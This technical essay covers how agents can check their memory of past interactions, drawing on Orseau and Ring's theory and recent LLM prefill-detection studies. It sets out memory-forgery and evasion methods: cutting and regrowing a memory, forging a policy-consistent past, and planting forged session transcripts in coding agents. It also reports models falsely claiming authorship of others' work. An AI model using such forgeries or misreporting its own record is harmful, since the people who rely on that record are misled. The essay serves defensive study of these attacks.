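# Checking an Agent's Memory of Past Interactions Against Trusted Outside Records

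## What has to match, and how a memory can be false

An artificial agent acts on its surroundings, receives information back, and chooses its next action partly from a stored record of what has happened so far. Anything that can write to the device holding that record can change it, so the agent's memory may include a purchase it never made or omit one it did make. To check its memory, the agent needs evidence that whoever altered the memory could not also alter, such as a clock, a counter, a third party's signed note, or a log of the commands a machine actually ran. There is little theory on this problem, and it dates back to a 2012 conference paper. The practical techniques come mostly from cryptographic record-keeping, and researchers have only recently begun to try them on agents that run on language models.

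### The agent and its history

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, which together make one interaction pair. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it remembers. The actual history is the sequence of pairs that really passed between agent and environment, and the recorded history is the sequence the agent finds in its memory. Standard theory assumes the two are identical, so it doesn't name them separately.

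*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its complete history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The paper models the agent and environment as two computing machines that exchange symbols over shared tapes. Each machine does its private work on tapes the other cannot reach, so the environment cannot alter what the agent has stored.

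Recent work still makes this assumption. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a new agent in this tradition, whose algorithm ends each pass by executing an action, observing the result and appending exactly that pair to the history. The appending step adds one pair, leaves all earlier pairs unchanged, and records the action the agent executed. In a mathematical definition, these properties hold without any mechanism to enforce them.

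Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and whom the game cannot rewrite. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau objected that any agent we actually program will be part of the world and computed by it. On a real computer, then, the agent's memory is part of the environment, and each part of the step that appends new interactions to it can go wrong independently of the others.

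### When a recorded history counts as true

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the assumption that an agent's memory is safe. In its model, the environment's output at each step becomes the agent's entire next memory, $m_{t+1} := o_t$, starting from an empty $m_1$. The environment may return the old history with one new pair appended, as a reliable memory would, or it may return a different list of pairs, longer or shorter. The agent computes its next action from whatever list it receives.

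They call a recorded history true when it meets two conditions.

- The number of entries is right: $|m_t| = t-1$ for every $t > 0$. At step $t$ the memory holds $t-1$ pairs, one for each completed interaction.
- Earlier entries survive: $(m_j)_{<t} = m_t$ for every $t > 0$ and every $j > t$, where $(m_j)_{<t}$ means the first $t-1$ pairs of $m_j$. Every earlier memory is a prefix of every later one.

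The memory is empty at step 1, holds one pair at step 2, and holds 1,000 pairs at step 1,001, the first 999 of which are the memory at step 1,000. Orseau and Ring call any recorded history that is not true counterfeit. They include accidents as well as deliberate forgery, and give amnesia after a car crash as an example.

Both conditions describe a whole run of memories over time, and the agent has only the current one. Later in the paper, Orseau and Ring stop writing the index $t$ on the memory because the environment has access to the step number and the agent does not. An agent that finds 990 pairs therefore cannot tell whether it is at step 991 with a complete memory or at step 1,001 with ten pairs missing. A trustworthy clock would supply the step number. The agent cannot test the prefix condition either, because it would need an earlier memory to compare with, and each new memory replaces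 the last. Storing a copy of the old memory inside the new one does not help, since whoever can alter the memory can alter the copy. The agent can sometimes catch a forgery by noticing an action its policy would never have chosen, but this gives it neither the step number nor the old memory.

### A gap in the definition

As written, a memory can count as "true" under the definition even if every action in it is wrong. Suppose an agent has two actions, *buy* and *wait*, and its policy is always to wait. The environment adds one pair to memory per step and never edits an old one, but it writes *buy* every time. After 1,000 steps, the memory holds 1,000 pairs, and every earlier memory is a prefix of every later one. Both of the definition's conditions therefore hold, although all 1,000 recorded actions are wrong.

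This leaves a gap in the proof of Orseau and Ring's first theorem, which is that some recorded histories are provably counterfeit. According to the proof, a history is counterfeit if the memory contains an action the agent would not have taken, but the always-*buy* memory contains a thousand such actions and still meets the definition of a true history. The proof also needs the premise that each newly added pair records the action actually taken. Orseau and Ring almost certainly intended this, because right after the definition they compare a true history to the ordinary history of an agent with unmodifiable memory, where the premise holds automatically. For actions, the repair is simply to require that the last pair of $m_{t+1}$ contain $a_t$.

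In this model the environment outputs only the memory, so there is no separate observation for the memory to record incorrectly. Whatever the newest pair gives as the observation is what the agent observed. Agents in use do receive observations separately from memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in agents that run on large language models, writes the update as $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$, where the input $x_t$, the action $a_t$, the environment's feedback $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$ all exist before the component $U$ turns them into a new memory. So an error can enter when a tool's reply is stored, even if the reply arrived correctly.

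An entry is true at the time of writing if it records the action the agent sent out and the observation that came back. The observation itself may still be inaccurate, as when a supplier lies about a delivery and the agent correctly logs what the supplier said.

### Three things to check

That leaves whether the memory has the right number of entries, whether earlier entries have been preserved, and whether each entry was true when it was added. An example will help distinguish these. An agent buys parts for a factory. Each of its actions is an order, a cancellation or a query, and each observation is the supplier's reply. It has had 1,000 interactions and is about to choose its 1,001st action.

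Suppose the storage fails after interaction 990 and the last ten pairs are lost. The agent finds 990 genuine pairs in the right order and may well reorder something it has just bought. Or suppose entry 400 records the reply "out of stock" and someone later changes it to "delivered". The count is right, but the agent believes an order was delivered when it was not. Or suppose the agent cancelled an order at interaction 700 and the program that writes its memory recorded "confirmed". The count is again right, and nobody has changed the entry since it was written.

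| What happens | Pairs in memory | Number right? | Earlier entries preserved? | Each entry true at writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage fails; the last ten pairs never arrive | 990 | no | yes | yes |
| Someone changes the reply in entry 400 | 1,000 | yes | no | yes |
| The memory writer puts the wrong action in entry 700 | 1,000 | yes | yes | no |
| Someone deletes the last ten pairs | 990 | no | no | yes |

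The agent finds the same 990 pairs whether storage of the last ten failed or someone deleted them. Only evidence that a longer memory once existed can distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because a storage failure calls for a repair, while a deletion calls for a search for an intruder.

The evidence needed differs from row to row as well. A reliable counter that reads 1,000 reveals that ten pairs are missing, but not that entries 400 and 700 were changed. A protected copy of the memory from step 500 reveals the change to entry 400, but a protected copy from step 800 would not reveal the change to entry 700, because it would also contain "confirmed". To detect that change, the agent needs a record from elsewhere in the chain, such as the ordering system's log of the commands it carried out.

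Language-model agents' memories routinely break the prefix condition, even without an attacker. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* stresses that, in a well-designed system, the update $U$ summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, rather than simply appending new entries. By Orseau and Ring's definition, nearly every such memory is counterfeit. The formal set-up of *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, separates the interaction history, which grows with every step and may outgrow what the model can read at once, from a compact memory state that the agent maintains. The three checks make sense for the interaction history, but counting entries or comparing prefixes can't show whether a summary is faithful to that history. So a designer who wants these checks has to keep a raw, append-only log beside the working memory, even if the agent rarely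 reads it.

### Who alters the memory, and what else they can reach

In Orseau and Ring's model, only the environment alters the agent's memory, but in real systems several parties might. Outsiders can plant entries. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a known attack in which someone places innocent-looking data in an agent's memory store, and the data becomes malicious when later retrieved. Users may also make legitimate changes. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes that users be able to add and delete an agent's memories and that agents be unable to edit them, which in effect treats the agent as another party to guard against. A user's legitimate deletion breaks the prefix condition just as an attacker's does, so a system that allows users to delete memories must record each deletion in a protected place to tell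 the two apart.

The checks depend more on what such a party can reach besides the memory than on who it is. In the mildest case, it can reach only the memory. Orseau and Ring study this case, holding the agent's code fixed to look at memory by itself. The agent can then still compare the record with its own policy and with any clock or log kept elsewhere.

A party that can alter both the memory and the clock can delete the last ten pairs and wind the counter back to 990, so that the two agree. The clock is then no longer an outside record, meaning evidence kept where whoever alters the memory cannot also alter it. Whether a record qualifies depends little on its physical location. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that in some environments an agent can get by with fewer stored observations because its surroundings preserve traces of the past. Those traces are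 outside the agent, but they can't serve as a check on its memory if the party that alters the memory can also rearrange them.

The worst case is a party that can alter both the agent's memory and its code. Orseau and Ring leave this case as an open question in the memory paper, commenting that the agent could no longer check that its past actions were its own, since it may have been a different agent at an earlier step. Their companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), formalizes this possibility with a model in which the agent proposes its next policy at each step and the environment determines the actual one. In the model's most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's own computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.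 Their doubt seems right for the narrower purpose of checking memory, because if every bit can be altered, including the bits that perform the check, the result of the check is not evidence of anything.

Any check must therefore assume that some data is safe from alteration by others. This data is its trusted state, and the aim is to keep it small. Replying to Orseau and Ring in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) calls the position of an agent whose whole memory is exposed seemingly hopeless. He thinks a more realistic agent has a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor modify, and a much larger vulnerable memory. In his proposal, the secure memory holds cryptographic keys that authenticate the rest.

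### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value, often 32 bytes, that a public procedure computes from data of any length. The procedure must be one for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A *keyed hash*, or message authentication code, mixes a secret key into the computation, so only someone who holds the key can produce or check the value. A *digital signature* is made with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

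A plain hash, a keyed hash and a signature each require different trusted state. If the buying agent stores a plain hash of its 1,000 pairs next to them, an intruder who changes entry 400 can compute a new hash and replace the old one. The hash therefore has to be stored where the intruder can't write. A keyed hash can be stored in the vulnerable memory, because an intruder without the key can't compute the right value for an altered list, though they could restore an older list together with its old value. The key must stay secret as well as unaltered, which is why Hibbard wants a secure memory that the environment can't even read. With a signature, the checker needs only the public key, which anyone may know as long as nobody replaces it.

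Orseau and Ring consider the related idea that an agent might encrypt its history, but object that this could work, at best, only where the environment lets the agent write to its own memory. Some environments in their model do not, but most computers do, so the objection has less force for a program with its own disk than for an agent in their theory. None of these methods would expose entry 700 as false, because the memory writer put down "confirmed" before anyone computed a value over the entry, and a keyed hash or signature over a false entry verifies just as well as one over a true entry.

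## Checking the record against the agent's own behaviour

An agent with no clock, counter or protected log can still check each entry in its memory by asking whether it would have taken that action, given what came before. This check needs no outside record and can catch an error that hashes and signatures miss, an action recorded incorrectly at the time it happened, but it is easy to defeat.

### Replaying the record

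A deterministic policy always chooses the same action from the same memory, so an agent that has one can replay its record. It starts from an empty memory, computes the action its policy would choose, and compares this with the first recorded action. It then adds the first recorded pair, computes the second action, compares again, and carries on to the end. Write $\dot a_i$ and $\dot o_i$ for the $i$-th recorded action and observation, where the dot is a reminder that either may be false. A record of $k$ pairs is policy-consistent if

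$$\dot a_i = \pi(\dot a_1 \dot o_1 \ldots \dot a_{i-1} \dot o_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every } i \le k.$$

This replay is the proof of Orseau and Ring's first theorem, once we add the premise missing from their definition. The theorem shows only that a record is false if it doesn't match the replay, because the agent can't have taken an action its policy would not have chosen. A record that matches the replay could still be false.

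Suppose the agent that buys factory parts has a policy of asking for a price, ordering if the quote is £10 or less, and otherwise asking again. Its memory shows a quote of £9 followed by an order. If someone later changes the £9 to £12, the replay produces another query where the record has an order, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong. If they change it to £8 instead, the policy still orders and the replay finds nothing. The test detects a changed observation only when the change would make the policy act differently from the record.

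The replay detects that the faulty memory writer recorded a confirmation when the agent had cancelled, because the policy still computes a cancellation at that point. But it does not detect the loss of the last ten pairs, because the first 990 pairs of a consistent record are also consistent.

This check requires the agent to trust its own policy. Accurate old entries may fail the replay if a developer has retrained the model since the agent acted, and a false record may pass if an intruder has changed the policy.

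### Cutting a memory and growing it again

The timing of the change also matters. Suppose someone changes the £9 quote to £12 before the agent responds to it. The agent reads £12 and asks for another quote, and its memory records the query. A later replay does not reveal the change, because the agent responded to the false quote as its policy required.

The second theorem of Orseau and Ring turns this into a method. They count a modification whenever one memory is not a prefix of the next. The theorem concerns a policy-consistent memory whose length keeps pace with the number of interactions, and its proof shows that the number of undetected modifications can keep pace too. The environment picks a constant $N$ greater than 2 and repeats four steps:

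1. Interact with the agent for $N$ steps and append every pair to its memory honestly.
2. Delete the newest $N/2$ pairs.
3. Replace the observation in the last remaining pair with a different one.
4. Go back to step 1.

With $N = 10$, each round uses ten interactions, leaves the memory five pairs longer and modifies it once. The totals below assume that the cut happens between one interaction and the next.

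| Rounds | Interactions so far | Pairs just before the cut | Pairs after the cut | Modifications so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 505 | 500 | 100 |

After 1,000 interactions the agent finds about 500 pairs, and all of them pass the replay. The real agent chose each surviving action by applying its policy to exactly the pairs that now precede it. The false observation in step 3 causes no mismatch because the environment has already deleted every action that responded to the original observation, and the agent's next action responds to the replacement. A smaller $N$ allows more changes in the same 1,000 interactions, up to 250 when $N = 4$.

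Orseau and Ring add that the environment may learn more from the agent than the agent can detect. In the example, the environment has seen 1,000 actions and the agent remembers half of them. A supplier who controlled the buying agent's memory could use this to bargain. It could quote £12 and, when the agent asked again, delete the second query and change the remembered quote to £11. It could then repeat the process until the agent ordered at £10. The agent would remember one quote and one order. A trustworthy counter of interactions would expose the missing exchanges, but the replay can't.

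### Forging a past with a copy of the policy

In the second theorem the environment uses the agent to produce the actions, but a forger with a copy of the policy doesn't need the agent. The forger runs the policy on an empty memory, writes down the action, and invents an observation. The forger then runs the policy on the record so far to get the next action, and keeps adding observations and actions this way until the false past is long enough. The record passes the replay because the forger built it by the same procedure the replay uses.

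With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ records of ten action-observation pairs. A deterministic policy leaves no choice about the actions, so only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of these records are policy-consistent, one for each sequence of observations. A forger who picks actions at random therefore passes about once in a thousand attempts, and less often for longer records, but one who runs the policy to get the actions always passes.

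The forger does lose direct control over the actions in the record. No policy-consistent record shows the buying agent placing an order straight after a £12 quote. To plant a memory of an order, the forger has to invent observations that would have led to one. For this agent a quote of £9 is enough, though for a more complicated policy the search for suitable observations might be long. The replay therefore limits false memories to things the agent might have done. This gives some protection against false memories of wildly out-of-character actions, but very little against a false memory of an ordinary purchase.

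Keeping the policy secret would stop a forger who needs a copy of it, but not an environment that cuts the real agent's memory short and has the agent continue from there. Secrecy is also impossible for many language models, because their developers have published the weights.

### Policies that choose at random

The proof of the first theorem needs a deterministic policy. If an agent instead waits with probability 0.99 and buys with probability 0.01 at each step, a single recorded purchase doesn't prove that the record is false, since the agent might have made it. A record of 1,000 purchases in a row has probability $0.01^{1000} = 10^{-2000}$, so the agent can call it false. But 1,000 genuine steps contain ten purchases on average, so the agent won't notice if a forger adds one or two more.

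The agent can only make a statistical judgement. It can multiply the probabilities its policy assigns to the recorded actions, but it must then choose a threshold below which to reject the record, and any threshold will sometimes reject a genuine record or accept a false one. If the policy picks uniformly among its actions, every record of a given length gets the same probability, so the test cannot distinguish genuine records from false ones.

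Orseau and Ring define policy-consistency only for deterministic policies and leave open what should replace it for random ones. This gap matters because they also show that in some memory-altering environments a randomly choosing agent earns more than any deterministic one. The agent could partly close the gap by computing each "random" choice from its memory and a secret key. It could then recompute its past choices exactly, which a forger without the key could not do. The method still fails against cutting and regrowing, because the real agent makes every choice with the real key.

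### Asking a language model whether it wrote something

Language-model agents usually have random policies, because the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and the surrounding program normally draws one according to those probabilities. An engineer with access to the model could run the statistical test directly by replaying a transcript and reading off the probability of each recorded token. Most researchers have used the simpler method of putting text the model did not produce into its side of a conversation and asking the model whether it wrote that text. They usually do this by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply and having the model continue from there.

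A model may object to inserted text merely because it is harmful, which says little about whether the model recognises its own writing. To avoid this, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used trivial preferences. They had GPT-5 write either-or questions, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and ended up with 1,527 distinct ones. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. This left between 346 and 673 questions for each of eight models. They then inserted text in one of three places:

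- the model's reasoning, broken off mid-sentence so that the model had to carry on from it;
- the first 25 or so words of its answer, also broken off;
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer.

The inserted text argued either for the model's usual choice or for the option it normally rejected. In the main experiment, the model under test had written this text itself, on instruction, so a foreign style could not reveal the insertion. The researchers then asked the model whether any of its earlier content had been inserted, and allowed it to answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first.

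When the text opposed its preference, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of altered reasoning, 35% of altered openings and 9% of altered earlier replies. It never flagged unaltered text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of altered reasoning and 66% of altered openings, and wrongly flagged up to 4% of unaltered text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

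The 9% is probably the most relevant Opus figure for checking a memory, because an agent reading back its record sees complete earlier turns and doesn't have to finish a sentence that someone else started.

Different prompting raised the rates substantially. Under the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of altered reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on altered earlier replies rose to about 70% when it was either allowed to reason first or given a description of the signs of an insertion. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing gives 50%. The model did worse than under the standard question in every condition when asked only whether it had written every word of its previous turns, with no mention of an attack, so an agent has little chance of finding an alteration unless it already suspects one.

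The 95% figure should also be discounted somewhat. Claude models don't accept text inserted into their hidden reasoning, so the researchers opened a visible reasoning block inside the reply. When Opus correctly detected altered reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an oddity of structure, nearly always the visible tag that opened the block. Opus rarely writes that tag in reply to a casual question, and someone editing a stored record in place would have no reason to leave one.

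### Style, formatting and success

For the other two kinds of insertion, most of the explanations were that the voice didn't sound right. Wang and colleagues tested this by having other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its argument. The rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and by about 23 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

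The reverse manipulation matters more for security, because a forger who can alter an agent's memory can usually also read it and find many genuine replies to imitate. When the researchers gave the writer of the insertions five of the target model's genuine replies to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rates fell from 89% to 4% on reasoning and from 66% to 3% on openings.

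Some models missed even absurd changes. When the researchers rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder flagged almost none of them, while Opus 4.5 flagged 93%. The researchers acknowledge that the pirate voice may have led some models to play along, so these rates are hard to compare with the others.

Longer records contain other cues about who wrote them. Wang and colleagues had six models work through software repair tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, then showed each model a finished transcript and asked whether it or another model had written it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of the author, and denied writing most of its own successful transcripts. Its balanced accuracy was 54% with the basic question and 86% when the question explained how insertions work and what signs to look for. An agent that rejects its own genuine history is no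 better off than one that accepts a false history, because an agent that buys parts, for example, will reorder what it has already ordered.

Other models made the opposite mistake and tended to claim work that had gone well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it answered that the work was its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." It apparently based its answer on the passing test at the end of the transcript, and an intruder could easily write a passing test into a log.

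Formatting also misled the models. The software that reloaded the transcripts had attached a tag to messages from GPT-5.2, which the model under test could see but people reading the transcript in the viewer could not. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages, and removing them shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. Any program that stores and reloads an agent's memory might leave similar marks on genuine entries.

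All these rates were measured by asking the models directly. Wang and colleagues also replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations and had 14 models continue them without being asked about tampering. For every model, fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned it. When asked for a suspicion score, however, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn above an original one about 80% of the time. It was poor at identifying which sentences in the turn were foreign, so an agent that correctly suspected a turn would still be unsure what to repair.

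A model may also drop a false position without recognising that it is false. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in nearly half of the altered-reasoning cases, often while still answering "me". On 331 weightier questions about ethics and power-seeking, it did so 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected explicitly, it treated the inserted text as a loaded question or as its own mistake, for example by calling a previous answer "overthought". An agent that explains a forged entry as its own mistake still accepts that it wrote the entry, even if it then rejects the position.

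### Altered reasoning

If a model checks a record by comparing it with what it would have done itself, it should be better at spotting changes to its own text than to another model's. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this on four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They took the models' written reasoning on science, general-knowledge and mathematics problems and altered it in half of the cases. Some alterations were drastic, such as deleting the second half of the reasoning or swapping in another model's reasoning on the same problem. They warned the models that changes were possible, because accuracy stayed at chance without a warning.

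Even with the warning, accuracy was only modestly above 50%, and the difference was often not significant. When half the reasoning was deleted, most results on two of the three problem sets were no better than chance. The models also did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, with no significant difference for any model. Napa and colleagues conclude that whatever ability the models have comes from noticing odd reasoning in general. This is a weaker test than the replay because it depends on an entry looking strange, and a forgery consistent with the agent's policy need not look strange.

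The models' results at locating a change fit this explanation. When told that someone had inserted one irrelevant step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the general-knowledge set. They located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent of cases, even when told that there was one. Napa and colleagues caution that they could test only models that accept inserted reasoning, and that later models may do much better.

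### Altered answers, with no prompt to look

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, left out the question. While a model answered a simple factual question, his program replaced each "the" in its output with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. He ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open-weight models, ranging from about 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had three other language models judge the replies.

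Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% overall said that a word had been replaced. Models that commented usually offered an innocent explanation, such as a typing error, a mistake in the user's question, or a joke of their own. One Gemma model noticed the stray "scarf" and claimed it had been trying to be playful.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). He takes this as a sign that every model registers the change internally. But the rise may not show that, because nonsense in the middle of a sentence makes the following words harder for any language model to predict,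 whoever wrote it. The size of the rise also had little relation to how often a model flagged its replies. The model with the largest rise flagged 13% of its replies, and the one that flagged most, at 46%, had a rise of only 0.18 nats.

### When the altered text is harmful

Models sometimes claim to have intended a reply whose opening was forced on them, even when the reply breaks their own rules. They might be expected to do better on such text, since a harmful reply is the nearest thing they have to an action the policy would never choose. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced ten open-weight models to begin their replies to 1,085 harmful requests with a compliant opening, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models described 25.3% of the replies as intended, counting only requests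 where the forced opening changed whether the model refused.

Not all of the other three quarters are detections, because a model that calls its reply an accident or a breach of its guidelines has not said that somebody else wrote part of it. To separate recognition from a general habit of saying yes, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the rate at which a model claimed altered replies from the rate at which it claimed unaltered ones. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 percentage points. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", however, it denied tampering almost every time, whether or not the reply had been altered, and the gap was zero. Answers that depend this much on the wording of the question are weak evidence that a model knows what it wrote.

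Further experiments suggest that the gap has more to do with refusal than with memory. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that is tied to refusing harmful requests. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from six models, the gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all of them. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in several models, and by about as much in Qwen3-14B, so refusal may not be the whole explanation. But when the researchers inserted harmless text on an unrelated subject, the gap stayed within one point of zero for the Qwen models, though the Gemma models still showed one. Most false entries that would damage a buying agent, such as an order it never placed, are also harmless as text.

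Training helped only with the question the models were trained on, where it widened the gap for every model of 8 billion parameters or more. It did not improve answers to the question about tampering, and results got worse in the three models where that question had produced a gap.

### Two separate signals inside the model

There is better evidence that models have some information about whether they wrote a text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then had each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. So a program with access to a model's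 probabilities might detect text that the model would wrongly claim as its own, though the experiment compared whole answers rather than single altered entries.

When a model reports an insertion in words, it seems to rely on something other than surprise or entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", started its reply with "Haggis is", and asked whether those words were a prefill. On five topics where this worked reliably, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. The researchers then left the reply unchanged but replaced the model's stored internal values for the request with those it would have computed from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The opposite replacement could make the model say that replies it had written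 were prefilled, on all eight topics they tried. Changing only the part of the signal related to surprise and entropy did not change the model's answer.

The model thus appears to compare the reply with what the request had led it to intend. This is close to asking "would I have done this?" and has the same weakness as the replay. When a model reads back a stored conversation, it recomputes its intention from the recorded request. A forger could therefore probably get the same result as the researchers by editing text alone, changing the recorded request to ask about haggis and inserting a reply about haggis.

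## Checking the number of interactions with a trusted clock

If cutting and regrowing has left the agent with only 500 pairs after 1,000 interactions, a trustworthy clock that counts interactions reveals the loss. Orseau and Ring call a recorded history *watch-consistent* if it has as many pairs as there have been interactions, so that $|m_t| = t-1$ at step $t$. This is the first of their two conditions for a true history. A watch-consistent history may still fail the second, which is that earlier entries survive.

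### What the count misses

A count shows only the net change. If the counter reads 1,000 and the memory holds 990 pairs, at least ten genuine pairs are missing, but an intruder might have removed 210 and added 200 fake ones. The agent also can't tell from the count which entries to distrust.

The clock check can't detect an intruder who replaces 200 pairs with 200 others, because the count stays correct. The newest 200 are the easiest to replace. A forger with a copy of the policy can run it from pair 801 onwards on invented observations, and the result passes both the replay and the count. Replacing pairs 401 to 600 is usually harder, because the policy, given the forged pairs, must still choose the 400 genuine actions that follow. But it is easy with the agent that buys factory parts. That agent asks again after any quote above £10, so an intruder can change 200 quotes of £12 to £11 without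 changing any of its actions.

### From elapsed time to a number of interactions

In Orseau and Ring's model, time advances by one step per interaction, so their watch counts interactions, whereas an ordinary clock measures seconds. If the agent acts exactly once every $\tau$ seconds, then $T$ seconds contain $T/\tau$ interactions. For example, an agent that acts once a minute has had 1,000 interactions after 60,000 seconds. If the interval varies from 50 to 70 seconds, 60,000 seconds is consistent with any number of interactions from 858 to 1,200, so a memory of 900 pairs passes the check.

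Averaging over many interactions helps if the intervals between them vary independently. If the intervals have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of interactions in a long time $T$ has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{T/\mu^3}$. With a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, this is about five interactions over 1,000 minutes, so ten missing pairs would look suspicious. But the calculation assumes that nobody manipulates the intervals, and a supplier can do so by changing how quickly it replies. It could reply in half the usual time, fit 1,000 interactions into 500 minutes, and then delete half of them. The remaining 500 pairs would match the number expected for the time elapsed on the clock.

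Language-model agents don't act at a fixed rate. A preliminary study in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared the number of visible events in a transcript with the time the run took, for 200 runs in each of two coding agents. The correlation between the logarithms of the two measures was 0.91 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.52 in OpenAI's Codex, which means they share about 83% and 27% of their variation. Even in Claude Code, the relationship is far too loose for running time to reveal ten missing pairs in a thousand.

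The same study has examples where elapsed time was a poor guide to the number of interactions. In 14 of 158 runs, GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish its task and then slept, so time passed with hardly any interactions. In another run, Claude Fable 5.1 had its answer after about 20 seconds of a requested 75, then kept calling the clock until the time was up. Each of those calls was an interaction, so an agent that checks its memory against a clock must count the checks too.

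A designer who wants an exact number therefore needs a counter that goes up by one whenever the agent acts and that can't be reset by anyone with write access to the memory. Several ordinary events complicate the counting.

- **Missed steps.** If an agent is due to act every minute and its computer is off for ten minutes, the clock implies ten more interactions than took place. A note in memory about the outage doesn't settle the matter, because an intruder who deletes ten pairs can add such a note. A counter of real actions avoids this problem, but a crash after the counter advances and before the pair reaches memory leaves the counter one ahead. If the designer tolerates a difference of one per crash, anyone who can cause crashes can delete one pair each time.
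- **Pauses.** An agent that waits overnight for a reply has one more interaction in the morning, however long it waited. A counter needs no correction for this, but a calculation from elapsed time has to subtract the wait, using a record of when it began and ended.
- **Restarts.** A counter that goes back to zero when the program restarts will disagree with an honest memory. Saving the count in the session file doesn't help if intruders can edit the file. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, inserted forged records into the saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. When the session resumed, all three loaded a correctly formatted forgery as a message from the user, in eight out of eight runs each.
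- **Copies.** Suppose someone copies the buying agent after 1,000 interactions, and the copies go on to have 50 and 30 more. A shared counter reads 1,080, but the memories hold 1,050 and 1,030 pairs, both of them honest. Separate counters that start at 1,000 would match the memories, but neither would reveal that the other copy exists.

### A time written into the prompt

A language model usually receives the time as text, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or from a tool, so whoever controls the prompt or tool can change it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that a system prompt could change the year a model gave as the current one, with up to 94.6% accuracy across 351 target years. Sometimes an attacker only needs to change the computer's clock, because the software that builds the prompt copies the date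 from it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that dates before 1970 made Llama-3.2-3B less accurate, but found no significant loss in the four models it tested from other families.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of giving an agent a false date. In 30 runs, a forged date in a note never changed what the agent did, because it ran the computer's own date command. When a tool returned a forged time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. The samples are small, with one model, gpt-6.1-sol, and five runs per condition in each of three coding agents. They also point out that an agent with no command line has no second clock. An intruder who deletes half of such an agent's memory could also make its time tool report half the elapsed time.

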